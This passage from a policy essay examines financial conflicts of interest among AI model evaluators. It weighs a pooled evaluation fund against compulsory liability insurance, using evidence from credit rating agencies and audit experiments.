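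Another tie remained after his exit. Zico Kolter, also a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became head of its safety committee. Gray Swan has tested models for OpenAI. Both roles are public, and Kolter's can be defended on the basis of his expertise, but a search limited to shareholders would miss the connection.

### Why fees can matter more than shares

If Anthropic's shares rise, Sequoia gains, but nobody at Irregular gets any of the money. For Sequoia's stake to bias a report, Sequoia would have to press Irregular's managers, or the managers would have to guess what Sequoia wanted. A developer's fee, by contrast, goes directly to the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator earns $3 million a year from a developer and believes that a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The report would cost it an expected $900,000 a year (0.3 × $3 million),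 and its managers can work that out without anyone pressing them.

Credit rating agencies provide a good test of whether who pays an evaluator affects its judgments, because they once earned their money from investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality, where an agency had the most to gain from leniency. This is strong evidence because both agencies rated the same bonds and only Standard & Poor's changed who paid it in 1974.

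The evidence from the mortgage boom is less clear. A US Senate investigation found that more than 90% of the top ratings given to subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 later fell to junk. Fees were not the only cause, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But John Griffin and Dragon Yuejun Tang (2012) found that one leading agency had often given top ratings to a larger part of a security than its own model supported. These departures from the model favoured the agency's clients, and errors in the model cannot explain them.

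Competition between evaluators doesn't necessarily make them more reliable. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, credit ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous and worse at predicting defaults. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* identifies the same danger in most plans for independent verification organisations (IVOs), since developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

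However, Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison (2003) studied downgrades of corporate bonds and concluded that rating agencies' concern for reputation outweighed their wish to please clients. The number of clients may explain why this finding differs from the evidence on mortgage securities. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency can risk annoying any one of them, whereas a small group of banks arranged most of the mortgage securities. AI evaluators have only a handful of large developers to sell to, so their position is much closer to that of the agencies rating mortgage securities.

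### A pooled fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie suggested, but a law would make developers pay into it. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator that assigns the work. Evaluators would submit plans as bids, and a committee would compare prices only among plans that were technically good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The evaluator would be paid for completing agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block.

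Kalkar and colleagues cite the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, as an example of voluntary funding. Meta gave $130 million to an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to top it up. The fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose could have a similar weakness at first, because they want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, to provide the initial money.

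An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, tested most of this design. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) had auditors assigned to a randomly chosen group of factories and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot separate the effect of assignment from that of the repeat measurements. Repeating an AI evaluation is also harder than measuring a chimney again, because the second team needs the same access to the model.

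In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never set up the system. Agencies and issuers had objected that assignment would reward mediocre agencies. Kalkar and colleagues try to avoid this problem in AI evaluation by letting reviews of an evaluator's past work affect its future assignments.

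The fund would remove some of the financial pressures on real evaluators but leave others. Irregular would no longer need to please OpenAI or Anthropic to win its next assessment, but Sequoia would still own shares in all three. Arena would change less, because its leaderboard is its own product and developers could still buy private tests from it directly. The fund's administrator could refuse to let Scale assess Meta. It should also keep Scale from assessing Meta's competitors, but that would leave Scale almost nothing to assess. AI evaluation fees would no longer put pressure on A-LIGN and Schellman to please developers, but both firms could still sell security audits to those developers.

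Accenture is the hardest case. Its joint business sells advice about Anthropic's product to other companies, so the ban that Kalkar and colleagues want on selling advice to the developer might not apply. To include Accenture, the ban would have to cover any significant income that depends on the developer, whoever pays it.

### Compulsory insurance

LawAI proposes to replace IVOs with insurers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that misjudged a model would lose its own money. LawAI notes that car insurers offer safety training and monitor driving because fewer accidents mean fewer claims.

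Suppose a developer needs $1 billion of cover and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year, for an expected cost of $10 million. If an evaluator misses a fault that raises the chance to 3%, the expected cost is actually $30 million, and the insurer loses an average of $20 million a year by not knowing. It would therefore be willing to pay $1 million for a thorough test. A developer might look for a more lenient insurer, as banks looked for lenient rating agencies, but that insurer would be charging too little for the risk it took on.

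But the punishment may come late. With a 3% chance of a claim each year, an insurer has a 74% chance of going ten years without one (0.97¹⁰), and the managers who sold the policy may have left by then. Before 2008 the insurer AIG promised to cover losses on highly rated mortgage securities. Even with its own capital at risk, it misjudged those securities so badly that it needed a government rescue. A limit on cover weakens the incentive further, since a disaster that did $100 billion of damage would cost the insurer in the example no more than one that did $1 billion.

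Insurers may not want the business either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat to a lack of information, since insurers of companies that use AI can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. According to the same analysis, insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. A compulsory insurance scheme could do better by requiring developers to give insurers' evaluators access, though a law could require the same access without insurance.

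| Evaluator | What the pooled fund would leave in place | What compulsory insurance would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, Arena | Shared investors; Arena's direct sales to developers | The same, though an insurer would have a reason to ask about them |
| Scale AI | Meta's 49%, unless the administrator excludes Scale | Meta's 49%, though a careful insurer would avoid Scale |
| A-LIGN, Schellman | Other audits for the same developers; private-equity owners | The same |
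| Accenture | The joint business with Anthropic | The joint business with Anthropic |

Both schemes take control of the evaluation fee away from the developer, but neither changes who owns the evaluator. The fund's administrator would have to trace each evaluator's owners before assigning work, but would face no penalty for missing one. An insurer would lose money by missing a tie only if that tie led to a claim. It might reasonably ignore a tie that made an evaluator too harsh on a competitor, because an overly harsh report doesn't cost the insurer anything.

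Insurance would also create new ties to trace. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company both certifies and insures AI products, and its chief executive was an early employee of Anthropic, according to Upstarts Media. Whether he still has Anthropic shares is not public. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers could instead sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a defined AI disaster happens. The buyers would have good reason to want strict evaluation, unless they owned more of the developer's shares than of its bonds. The developer would issue the bonds through a special purpose vehicle, so outsiders might not be able to identify the buyers.
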